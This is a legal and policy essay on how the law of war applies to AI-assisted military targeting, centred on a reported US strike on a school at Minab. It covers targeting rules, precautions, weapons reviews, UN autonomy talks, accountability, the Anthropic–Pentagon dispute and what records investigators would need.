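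The first attack would raise a serious legal problem even in a war. Two men survived the opening strike and were clinging to the wreckage when another strike killed them. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Officials replied that the commander was finishing the destruction of the boat and its cargo.

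### Whether this person may be attacked

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets unless they are wounded, surrendering or serving as medics or chaplains. Members of armed groups rarely wear uniforms, so most disputes are about people who look like civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

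The ICRC's 2009 guidance is usually the starting point for interpreting "direct part". It sets three conditions. The act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or to harm protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. The person must also be acting for one side against the other. Planting a roadside bomb meets all three conditions, but selling food to the bomber does not.

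A civilian who plants one bomb and goes home regains his protection from attack, at least until he sets out again. The guidance adds the idea of a continuous combat function so that full-time fighters do not regain protection each time they go home. Someone whose lasting role in an armed group is to fight, or to plan or command the fighting, remains a lawful target while he holds that role, even when he is asleep.

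The US position is broader. The Pentagon's law of war manual lets forces attack people who belong to a hostile armed group, formally or in practice, whether or not they have a combat role. It also rejects "revolving door" protection, under which someone who attacks repeatedly could not lawfully be targeted between attacks.

The two views differ on bomb makers. Under the ICRC's guidance, assembling a bomb in a workshop doesn't directly cause the explosion, so a man who does nothing else may still be a civilian. Under the American approach, he is a target if he belongs to the group. The same problem is sharper with financiers and recruiters. The network analysis that McNeal describes could rank an accountant near the top, but his value to the group doesn't determine whether he is a lawful target.

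The drug producers on NATO's target list in Afghanistan were a similar case. The argument for listing them was that their profits funded the insurgency. But the money had to pass through several people before it paid for an attack, which helps to explain the German general's objection.

### What an entry in a database proves

An entry in the Disposition Matrix, a terrorist designation or a score from software such as Lavender does not give a person any legal status under the law of war. A government can designate someone a terrorist for purposes such as freezing money. The entry, designation or score may contain or summarise evidence that the person has a combat role, and a reviewer needs that evidence.

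Anyone deciding whether a person is a lawful target needs to know when that person's activities took place. Bilal el-Berjawi sent money to al-Qaeda's allies before he returned to Somalia, and al-Shabaab later called him a commander. In the ICRC's view, he was still a civilian when he was sending money and became a lawful target when he took on the role of commander. A file that merges the two activities into "al-Qaeda operative" doesn't show when his status changed.

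Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual previously stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under its July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for how much doubt forbids an attack. Some doubt remains in nearly every strike, so the presumption of civilian status can't mean that any doubt at all forbids one. But when someone spends 20 seconds checking a score that is wrong one time in ten, considerable doubt remains that a few more minutes might resolve. On SKYNET's figures, a flagged phone would usually belong to somebody innocent.

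Signature strikes can pass this test. Men firing mortars show by their conduct that they are taking part in hostilities, even if the attackers don't know who they are. But meeting in a valley where militants operate is very weak evidence that men of fighting age are taking part. In Afghanistan, the military habitually recorded unidentified dead men as enemies, which reversed the presumption of civilian status after the strike. Reviewers therefore can't rely on those records to establish what the attackers knew beforehand.

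### Whether this building is a military objective now

Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers "a definite military advantage". Both conditions must hold "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An old barracks that has become a school does not meet them, even if the original record was accurate when it was made.

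The four ways an object can contribute differ in how quickly they change. A tank or a military radar is military by nature and stays so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a target through its use when it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. For this reason, the ICRC wants governments to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The distinction would also help users of ordinary target databases, because entries based on use or location need the most frequent checks.

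A fighter's home is usually a civilian object, even when he is in it. The army may be allowed to attack him there, but the commander must fully count the expected harm to his family and neighbours. These rules would apply to the houses that "Where's Daddy?" reportedly identified.

The United States counts more objects as military targets than most governments do. Under its manual, these include things that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, and US forces bombed Islamic State's oil trucks and stores of cash on that basis. The ICRC and many states require a closer link to military action. A reviewer who finds a bank or an oil depot on a target list therefore needs to know which definition the staff used.

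Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object such as a school isn't serving the enemy. Just Security argues that a working school leaves no room for doubt. That is right about the building, but the staff had no reason to apply the presumption, because their database wrongly listed the school as part of a naval base.

If senior officers were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was old, as CNN reported, they also had reason to doubt every entry that nobody had recently checked. In that case, the presumption protects civilians only if the warning reaches the person approving each target.

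Just Security and the US government also differ on honest mistakes. Just Security treats the duty as objective, so directing an attack at a school is a violation even if everyone involved believed it was a barracks, although their belief may reduce their blame. The US government holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the duty. In practice, much of the argument under either view is about how the staff checked the target, because nobody can judge whether a belief was reasonable without examining those checks.

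### What "everything feasible" requires

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify the target. Governments usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. A headquarters with satellites and months to plan therefore has to do much more than a patrol under fire, which may have only seconds and one pair of binoculars.

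Software that makes checking faster ought to raise the standard of checking that the law requires. If an army has a program that can compare a database entry with last week's image in a few seconds, it can hardly claim that the comparison is impracticable. But if the army uses the time saved to strike more targets, reviewers may have no more time for each target than before, and perhaps less.

A commander can defend a high tempo of strikes because surprise has military value and soldiers may leave a barracks after the first bombs fall. But this argument is much weaker for a fixed site, such as the Minab building, than for a launcher about to fire. If the commander's own schedule caused the shortage of time, he should have to show what advantage the schedule brought.

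In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's air campaign, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy. It said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and that a few failures don't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

A success rate is a sensible way to judge a campaign, but it can hide the effect of tempo, because the number of mistakes grows with the number of strikes even if the rate stays the same. An army that speeds up its strikes therefore has a reason to make its checks more accurate, even if its earlier error rate was acceptable.

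Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. It says the use of years-old records of a fixed site at Minab is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, since ordinary satellite images showed that the site had changed. It treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from hitting the school. This is the stronger of the two charges against the United States, because it doesn't depend on how one treats honest mistakes.

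Even after launch, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The disputed interval between the missiles at Minab therefore matters legally, particularly since newer Tomahawks can receive instructions in flight.

### When expected civilian harm is excessive

Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander must judge both before the strike. The number of civilians actually killed can be evidence that the commander judged badly, but it isn't proof.

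There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. In the Galić case in 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test leaves commanders considerable discretion, but they can't ignore information they already hold, including what they know about the errors in their own systems.

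Those errors affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose an army expects 15 civilians to die if it bombs a junior fighter's home. One in ten of the men on its list isn't a fighter and, to use a made-up figure for illustration, three in ten aren't at home when the bomb falls. The chance of killing a fighter is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. The army should then expect about 24 civilian deaths for every fighter it kills, rather than the 15 that a planner who trusted the list and the alert would expect.

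Israeli officers described a standing limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for strikes on junior fighters, but such a limit can't replace judging each strike separately. The military advantage of killing one junior fighter may be large or nearly nothing, yet the same limit applies to all of them. The Israeli army says its commanders weigh each strike separately. If they do, their records should include strikes they refused even though the forecast of civilian deaths was under the limit.

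Good faith also matters in forecasting civilian harm. Just Security points out that a low forecast rests on false premises if the building was wrongly believed to be empty, as at Minab, so a reviewer has to check how the target was verified before giving the forecast any weight.

### Whether the law should judge the tool or the decision

The ICRC accepts that software that supports targeting decisions could help armies protect civilians by giving them better information, and it doesn't seek a ban. But it is concerned that people may stop making the decisions that the law assigns to them, so it wants the software to support human judgement without replacing it. People must make the legal assessments, and they need enough time and understanding to question the software's output.

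Many military lawyers argue that existing law already covers targeting software. The legal test is whether a commander decided reasonably on the information he had, which may come from a scout, a map or an algorithm. They often cite General Lothar Rendulic, who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because, given what he knew, he could honestly have believed the destruction was necessary. On this view, special rules for software would penalize armies for using a tool that may perform better than a tired analyst.

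The lawyers are right that a bad decision isn't more lawful because a person made it unaided. But their standard requires some inquiry into the tool. A commander who trusts a scout usually knows the scout's record. Unless he also knows how often Maven mislabels vehicles and whether it warns of old data, he has little basis for calling his reliance on it reasonable. Just Security argues that nobody can delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm.

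The remaining disagreement is about timing. A court or an inquiry can apply the reasonableness test only after a strike, and usually to one strike at a time. The ICRC wants safeguards in place before a tool shapes thousands of decisions. Since militaries publish so little about individual strikes, the case for prior safeguards seems stronger, though these needn't require a new treaty.

### Weapons reviews and the US autonomy directive

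Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy for decades.

It is unclear whether the duty to review new weapons and methods of warfare covers software that only recommends targets. Maven is hard to classify because it helps to decide what a bomb hits but can't damage anything itself. A government could reasonably treat a new way of choosing targets as a method of warfare and review it. A government that disagreed could still run the same tests voluntarily, and they would cost little compared with the system.

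Reviewers would also have to reassess the software when it changes. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, called for a review whenever a modification significantly affects how such a weapon identifies or selects targets. By analogy, replacing a language model in Maven or retraining an image model might call for a new review.

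The Pentagon has a separate rule for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

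The directive has a second category, semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out and rank them. Maven seems to do similar work, but on the most natural reading the directive doesn't cover it, because the category applies to weapon systems and Maven is a separate program that recommends targets. A ship can fire a Tomahawk without it. If the Pentagon treated the software and the missile as one system, that system would probably be semi-autonomous and would need testing, but normally not senior approval.

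Much then depends on what it means to "select" a target. An officer who studies a building before ordering a strike meets the definition, but so, at least on paper, does one who accepts a ranked list of 50 sites in a minute. The directive's category therefore identifies who authorized the strike but gives very little information about how well that person understood the target.

### What the UN talks would cover

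On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to have experts draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. The 128 members decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators called the deal better than nothing.

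In September, the experts agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that recommends a target and then waits for a person to order the attack falls outside it.

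The boundary between an autonomous weapon and the systems that support it is not firmly settled. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording drops this requirement. EJIL: Talk! argues that the change could cover sensors and analysis software across a network if they are capable of sending data to an autonomous weapon, and might make them subject to Article 36 reviews. The group's chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

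The chair also said for the record that the test is a system's capability, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. If an army connected Maven to armed drones and could switch off the step in which an officer approves each strike, the combined system might count as an autonomous weapon even while the officer was still approving strikes. Maven on its own, with a person passing its recommendations to a separate unit, would not count as one.

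The chair distinguished targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system selects. An army could exploit this distinction by having an officer adopt a list of names that software compiled. The officer could then claim to have determined the targets, although the software selected every one.

Turkey's statement at the same meeting shows that the text might have little effect. Turkey accepted the wording on condition that it created no new obligations, and said that states outside Additional Protocol I, including Turkey, would conduct legal reviews only as their own obligations required. It also rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control.

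In the December 2025 draft, the request that states reduce automation bias applied only to lethal autonomous weapons. It did not cover decision-support systems, although an officer approving targets from one has at least as much opportunity to defer to the machine. Governments that want to include these systems can propose it when the experts meet in 2027, but any one of the 128 members could block the change under the consensus rule.

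## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken strike

A government can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody who took part committed a crime. An officer may have neglected his duty without committing a war crime, and the company that built the software may owe the victims nothing. Each kind of responsibility requires different proof, as the Minab school strike shows.

| Who | What an accuser must prove | Minab, on the public evidence |
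|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces carried out the strike, and the strike broke a rule | Probably met |
| Whoever planned or approved it | For a war crime, intent or (in some courts) recklessness | Disputed |
| A commander, for what subordinates did | A subordinate's crime that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Fails unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| A service member who neglected a duty | A duty he knew or should have known about, and at least negligence | Plausible, if investigators can name him |
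| A civilian analyst | For dismissal or a reprimand, poor work | Unknown |
| A supplier | For a crime, knowing help; for damages, a claim that a court will hear | Very unlikely |
| An ally | Help given with knowledge of the unlawful act | No public evidence |

### What the state owes

Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that violations of the law of war by US forces are "internationally wrongful acts" of the United States. An accuser has to show who fired and which rule the strike broke, but doesn't have to find a guilty individual. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, makes a state liable to pay compensation for violations by its armed forces.

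The use of a Tomahawk at Minab shows that the United States fired. It is less clear who carried out the strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day, which killed at least 22 people. A UN mission blamed the United States for that strike too, but Central Command said in March that its forces had launched no strikes into Lamerd.

Collecting the money is harder because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s and has since ended the friendship treaty that Iran used to bring cases there. Iran relied on that treaty after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It also paid China $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It did not admit to breaking the law in either case, so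 a payment for Minab might also come without an admission.

### Whether the Minab strike was a war crime

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters, published its report on 17 September 2026. The report also accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity. The investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and examined satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). They wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev.

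The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime by the United States, specifically an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian objects (paragraph 126, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). It considered the failure to update the record and confirm the target worse than negligence. It concluded that US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly (quoted by Reuters in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

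The analysis that Just Security published in March found a probable breach of the duty to take precautions, but not a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking a civilian object is a crime only if the attacker does it intentionally. Nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

The two conclusions differ partly because they rest on different legal tests. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers read it as excluding recklessness. Gabor Rona, who helped draft the definitions of the ICC's crimes, recalls in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the drafters deliberately left failure to take precautions out of those definitions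 because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. A gross failure to verify may still be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness at trial, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

The crime the mission chose also fits the facts awkwardly. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, yet Rona notes that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker doesn't care what he hits. The mission could argue that someone who fires at unchecked coordinates doesn't care either, but that reasoning would turn many careless mistakes into war crimes. Additional Protocol I also counts an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The critic at Opinio Juris, who has no doubt that the United States committed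 other war crimes in Iran, found the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, was more sympathetic but thought the mission could have made a better case.

The mission also attributes awareness of the risk to "the US". An analyst knew in 2019 that the building was a school, senior officers reportedly knew in 2026 that the target data was old, and the planners knew the coordinates. It may be fair to combine this knowledge when judging a state, but a criminal court has to find beyond reasonable doubt that one person was aware of the risk. That is a much higher standard than reasonable grounds. The mission's finding is therefore a good reason to open a criminal investigation, but it falls well short of what a conviction requires.

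Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is unsuited to giving the public the clarity it wants right after an attack that kills civilians. He is right about intent, which outsiders can rarely see. They can more easily judge whether the attacker took precautions, because the playground is visible in a satellite image from 2018.

### How the reported warnings change the case

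The March analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the building. If CNN's July report is accurate, senior officers bypassed warnings that the target data was old, so they knew more than the analysis assumed, but they still did not know that the building was a school.

Suppose that, on average, an entry on a list of 1,000 targets has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that the list contains at least one wrong entry is then more than 99.99 per cent. A prosecutor would argue that a commander who ignored the warning was virtually certain to hit something he shouldn't. The defence would reply that he had a 99 per cent chance of being right about Minab, and criminal courts usually try one attack at a time. The answer might depend on whether he could easily have separated old entries from recent ones, since an entry that nobody had checked in ten years would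 be much more likely than average to be wrong.

The warnings greatly strengthen the case that commanders failed to take feasible precautions. They also support an argument that the commanders were reckless, but they don't show intent. A warning attached to the Minab entry itself, with the name of the officer who dismissed it, would be far more damaging.

Command responsibility may not be the right charge for a mistaken strike. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. Article 28 of the Rome Statute reserves the conscious-disregard test for civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary, and is stricter on military commanders, who also answer for crimes they should have known about. Under either test, a superior answers for crimes his subordinates committed. If the planners honestly believed they were aiming at a naval building, they committed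 no war crime, and a prosecutor would have to charge their commander over his own decision to go ahead.

Rona thinks those who set the policy are more exposed to prosecution than those who fired. Defence Secretary Hegseth has denounced "stupid rules of engagement" and called for "maximum lethality", and a prosecutor could use those words if they led to rule changes that caused the strike. That would be hard to prove because the database error predates his policies by years. His cuts to the staff who might have caught the error would be better evidence.

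### Dereliction of duty and lesser penalties

According to Just Security, a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. If an identifiable service member failed to update the record, a court-martial could try that person.

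Article 92 doesn't cover the Defense Intelligence Agency's civilian analysts, who can lose their jobs but can't be court-martialed for this. Military law generally sets a five-year limit on such charges, which had already passed when the missile hit, unless a court treated the failure to pass on the 2019 note as a continuing neglect of duty. Punishing the analyst who wrote the note would be perverse anyway, since that analyst was apparently the only person who recorded the change.

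Past cases have mostly ended in administrative discipline. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the strike wasn't a war crime because the crew hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody.

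Civilian courts could in theory go further. Rona argues that the failure to take precautions is a crime under the US War Crimes Act, because the act incorporates a Hague rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. He counts the school among them. His reading seems strained, since a later article of the same rules mentions education separately, and American courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. But the act allows the death penalty when a war crime kills someone, so there is no time limit on prosecution in such cases, and a later administration could prosecute unless a president had issued pardons.

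The ICC currently has no jurisdiction because neither country has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but doing so would expose its own officials to investigation over the killing of protesters. Other countries can prosecute some war crimes wherever they happen, though in practice that would mostly threaten former officials who travel.

### Why courts rarely reach the merits

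American judges have usually dismissed drone cases before deciding whether a strike was lawful. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen. Judge John Bates ruled that the father had no right to sue on his son's behalf and that targeting abroad was a political question for the elected branches. A drone strike killed Anwar in September 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, two weeks later.

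The family sued again, this time for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer held that a court could hear such a claim, and that the complaint plausibly alleged that killing Anwar violated his right to due process. But she dismissed the suit because Congress had created no right to damages for such a case. She declined to create one herself because it would draw courts into military decisions. She also held that killing Abdulrahman by mistake would at most be negligence, which doesn't violate the Constitution.

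Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, said he had narrowly escaped five strikes in Syria in 2016. He sued together with Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief whose phone had scored highly in the NSA's SKYNET programme. In 2018 Judge Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim because a place in SKYNET didn't show that he was on a kill list. She let Kareem's claim go ahead until the government invoked state secrets, and then dismissed it too. An appeals court upheld the result in 2021 for a different reason. Kareem didn't have the secret list he would have needed to show that the United States was targeting him, and the court said he hadn't plausibly shown it because several forces were dropping bombs in Syria.

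Foreign families have fared no better in court. Relatives of Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric who preached against al-Qaeda and died in a 2012 strike, lost their case in 2017 when the appeals court in Washington held that it raised a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed, but criticized congressional oversight as "a joke".

### Allies who supply intelligence or bases

A state that helps another to break international law shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances of the unlawful act. That condition can be hard to meet, because an ally may pass on a phone number without learning how the recipient uses it. Noor Khan, whose father had died in a strike in Pakistan, challenged Britain's supply of intelligence to the CIA. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case in 2014 because it would have had to pass judgment on American conduct.

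The Jaber family also took their case to Germany. The US air base at Ramstein relays control signals between crews in America and drones over Yemen, and the family wanted the German government to make sure the strikes were lawful. A higher administrative court in Münster partly agreed in 2019, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed that ruling the next year.

In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the family, but it held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate international law. The court saw no such danger here. It left the German government considerable room to judge another state's conduct, and thought the American view of who is a lawful target was at least defensible.

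One mistaken strike would probably not meet the test, which requires systematic violations. An ally that learned of repeated strikes on unverified old targets would have more reason to worry. In the Minab case, all the known errors occurred in American databases and headquarters.

### The duty to investigate

States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their forces. Just Security bases this duty on customary law and adds that the Pentagon's manual and a standing instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff also require it. The duty begins with a credible allegation, so the Pentagon cannot wait for someone else to prove a violation.

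A US official told CNN that the American investigators had to be independent of Central Command. That is better than letting the command investigate itself, but the investigators still work for the department whose policies are in question. UN rights chief Volker Türk urged Washington in March to finish the inquiry, according to The News (2026), but nine months after the strike the Pentagon still hasn't published the findings. A secret inquiry might satisfy part of the duty, but outsiders can't tell whether the investigators asked about the warnings.

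Lawmakers have asked Hegseth about Maven's part in the strike and demanded the findings. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted Congress to hold a hearing on how the military now tells civilians from combatants, including the role of automated systems. Lawmakers can't compel an answer by letter, but a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold funding if the majority party agrees.

### What suppliers owe, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

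Families who sue a weapons supplier in the United States face a precedent from the Vincennes case. The families in that case sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because the law bars suits against the government over combat activities in wartime and the court extended that protection to the contractors.

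Contractors have a second defence if the government approved precise specifications and the product met them. The defence fails if the supplier knew of a danger and didn't warn the government. This matters for software like Maven because Palantir would know whether a missing alert meant that the data was current or only that nobody had switched the alerts on. The government may be the only party able to hold a supplier to this requirement, through its contract.

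To convict a supplier's employee of helping with a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show at least that the employee knew about the crime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A company that doesn't know what customers do with its model will seldom be guilty of helping them commit war crimes, so it has little legal reason to find out.

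Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier.

The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals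 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

A supplier that can restrict how its product is used has some responsibility for the uses it allows, and the Pentagon objects to suppliers having that control. If the government wins this dispute, officials will find it hard to blame a model's maker for a strike. Anthropic's limits cover autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, so they would not have prevented the Tomahawk strike on the school, which officers planned and ordered.

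### Whether software creates a responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about who is responsible for a machine's actions since Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it does, so blaming them seems unfair. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could properly be held responsible for a war crime the machine committed.

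The argument is weaker for software that only recommends targets, because a person approves each strike. Prindle Institute (2026) offers a version that fits such software better. In its account of Minab, which its author labels as speculation, several small errors add up and it becomes difficult to say who is responsible. Rona adds that people who expect no blame have less reason to be careful.

Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they had AI. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, and it arose in the Kabul strike even though no software proposed the target. At Minab, the duties are easy enough to assign. The Defense Intelligence Agency had to keep its record current, Central Command had to verify the target, and any commander who received the warnings had to act on them or explain why not. But the victims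 lack a published inquiry, a willing prosecutor and a court with jurisdiction.

The main problem seems to be that people who are responsible for unlawful or mistaken strikes are not held to account. But there are also real gaps in responsibility. A dozen people can each be slightly careless and together cause a terrible result, without anyone's share being bad enough for a criminal charge. A reviewer may also reasonably trust a tool because nobody told him how often it was wrong. A military can close much of this gap in advance by making one named officer answerable for the age of the data and another for testing the software. The officers who approved names in Gaza in 20 seconds bear some blame, but whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough deserves more.

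### The records an investigator would need

Software could make responsibility for a strike easier to trace than it was with paper, because a computer can record every step. If nobody keeps those records, tracing it may be impossible.

| Record | What it would show about Minab |
|---|---|
| Every version of the target's database entry, with dates and editors | When someone last reviewed the code, and whether the 2019 note was reachable |
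| The images and reports linked to the entry on the day | Whether a reviewer could have seen the playground |
| The software's recommendation, rank and alerts, with the version that produced them | Whether Maven proposed the site, and whether it warned that the data was old |
| The name and role of each reviewer, and which files each one opened | Who checked the target and who only approved it |
| The time of each step | Whether the review took an hour or 14 seconds |
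| Every override, with a name and a reason | Who bypassed the warnings, and whether "expediency" was the reason |
| Messages after the first impact | Whether anyone could have stopped the second missile |

The recommendation has to be saved as the user saw it. A language model can give a different answer to the same question the next day, so rerunning it is weak evidence of what the user saw. The current version of Maven also can't show what a planner saw in February, because Palantir has added checks since then.

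Cost is a poor reason not to keep these records. If the file on each target were 100 megabytes, the files for 13,000 targets would total 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Secrecy is a stronger reason, but investigators and judges can hold security clearances, and the military could publish the times and the number of overrides without naming a source.

Logged times can mislead investigators about how carefully someone reviewed a target. A file may stay open for an hour while the reviewer is at lunch, and a quick approval may follow a week of work in another program. Investigators also shouldn't blame the last reviewer simply because his name is in the log, which might also show that his superiors had given him 300 targets for the shift. The unit under investigation shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log, so a copy should go automatically to an office outside the chain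 of command, such as the inspector general's, before the missile is launched.
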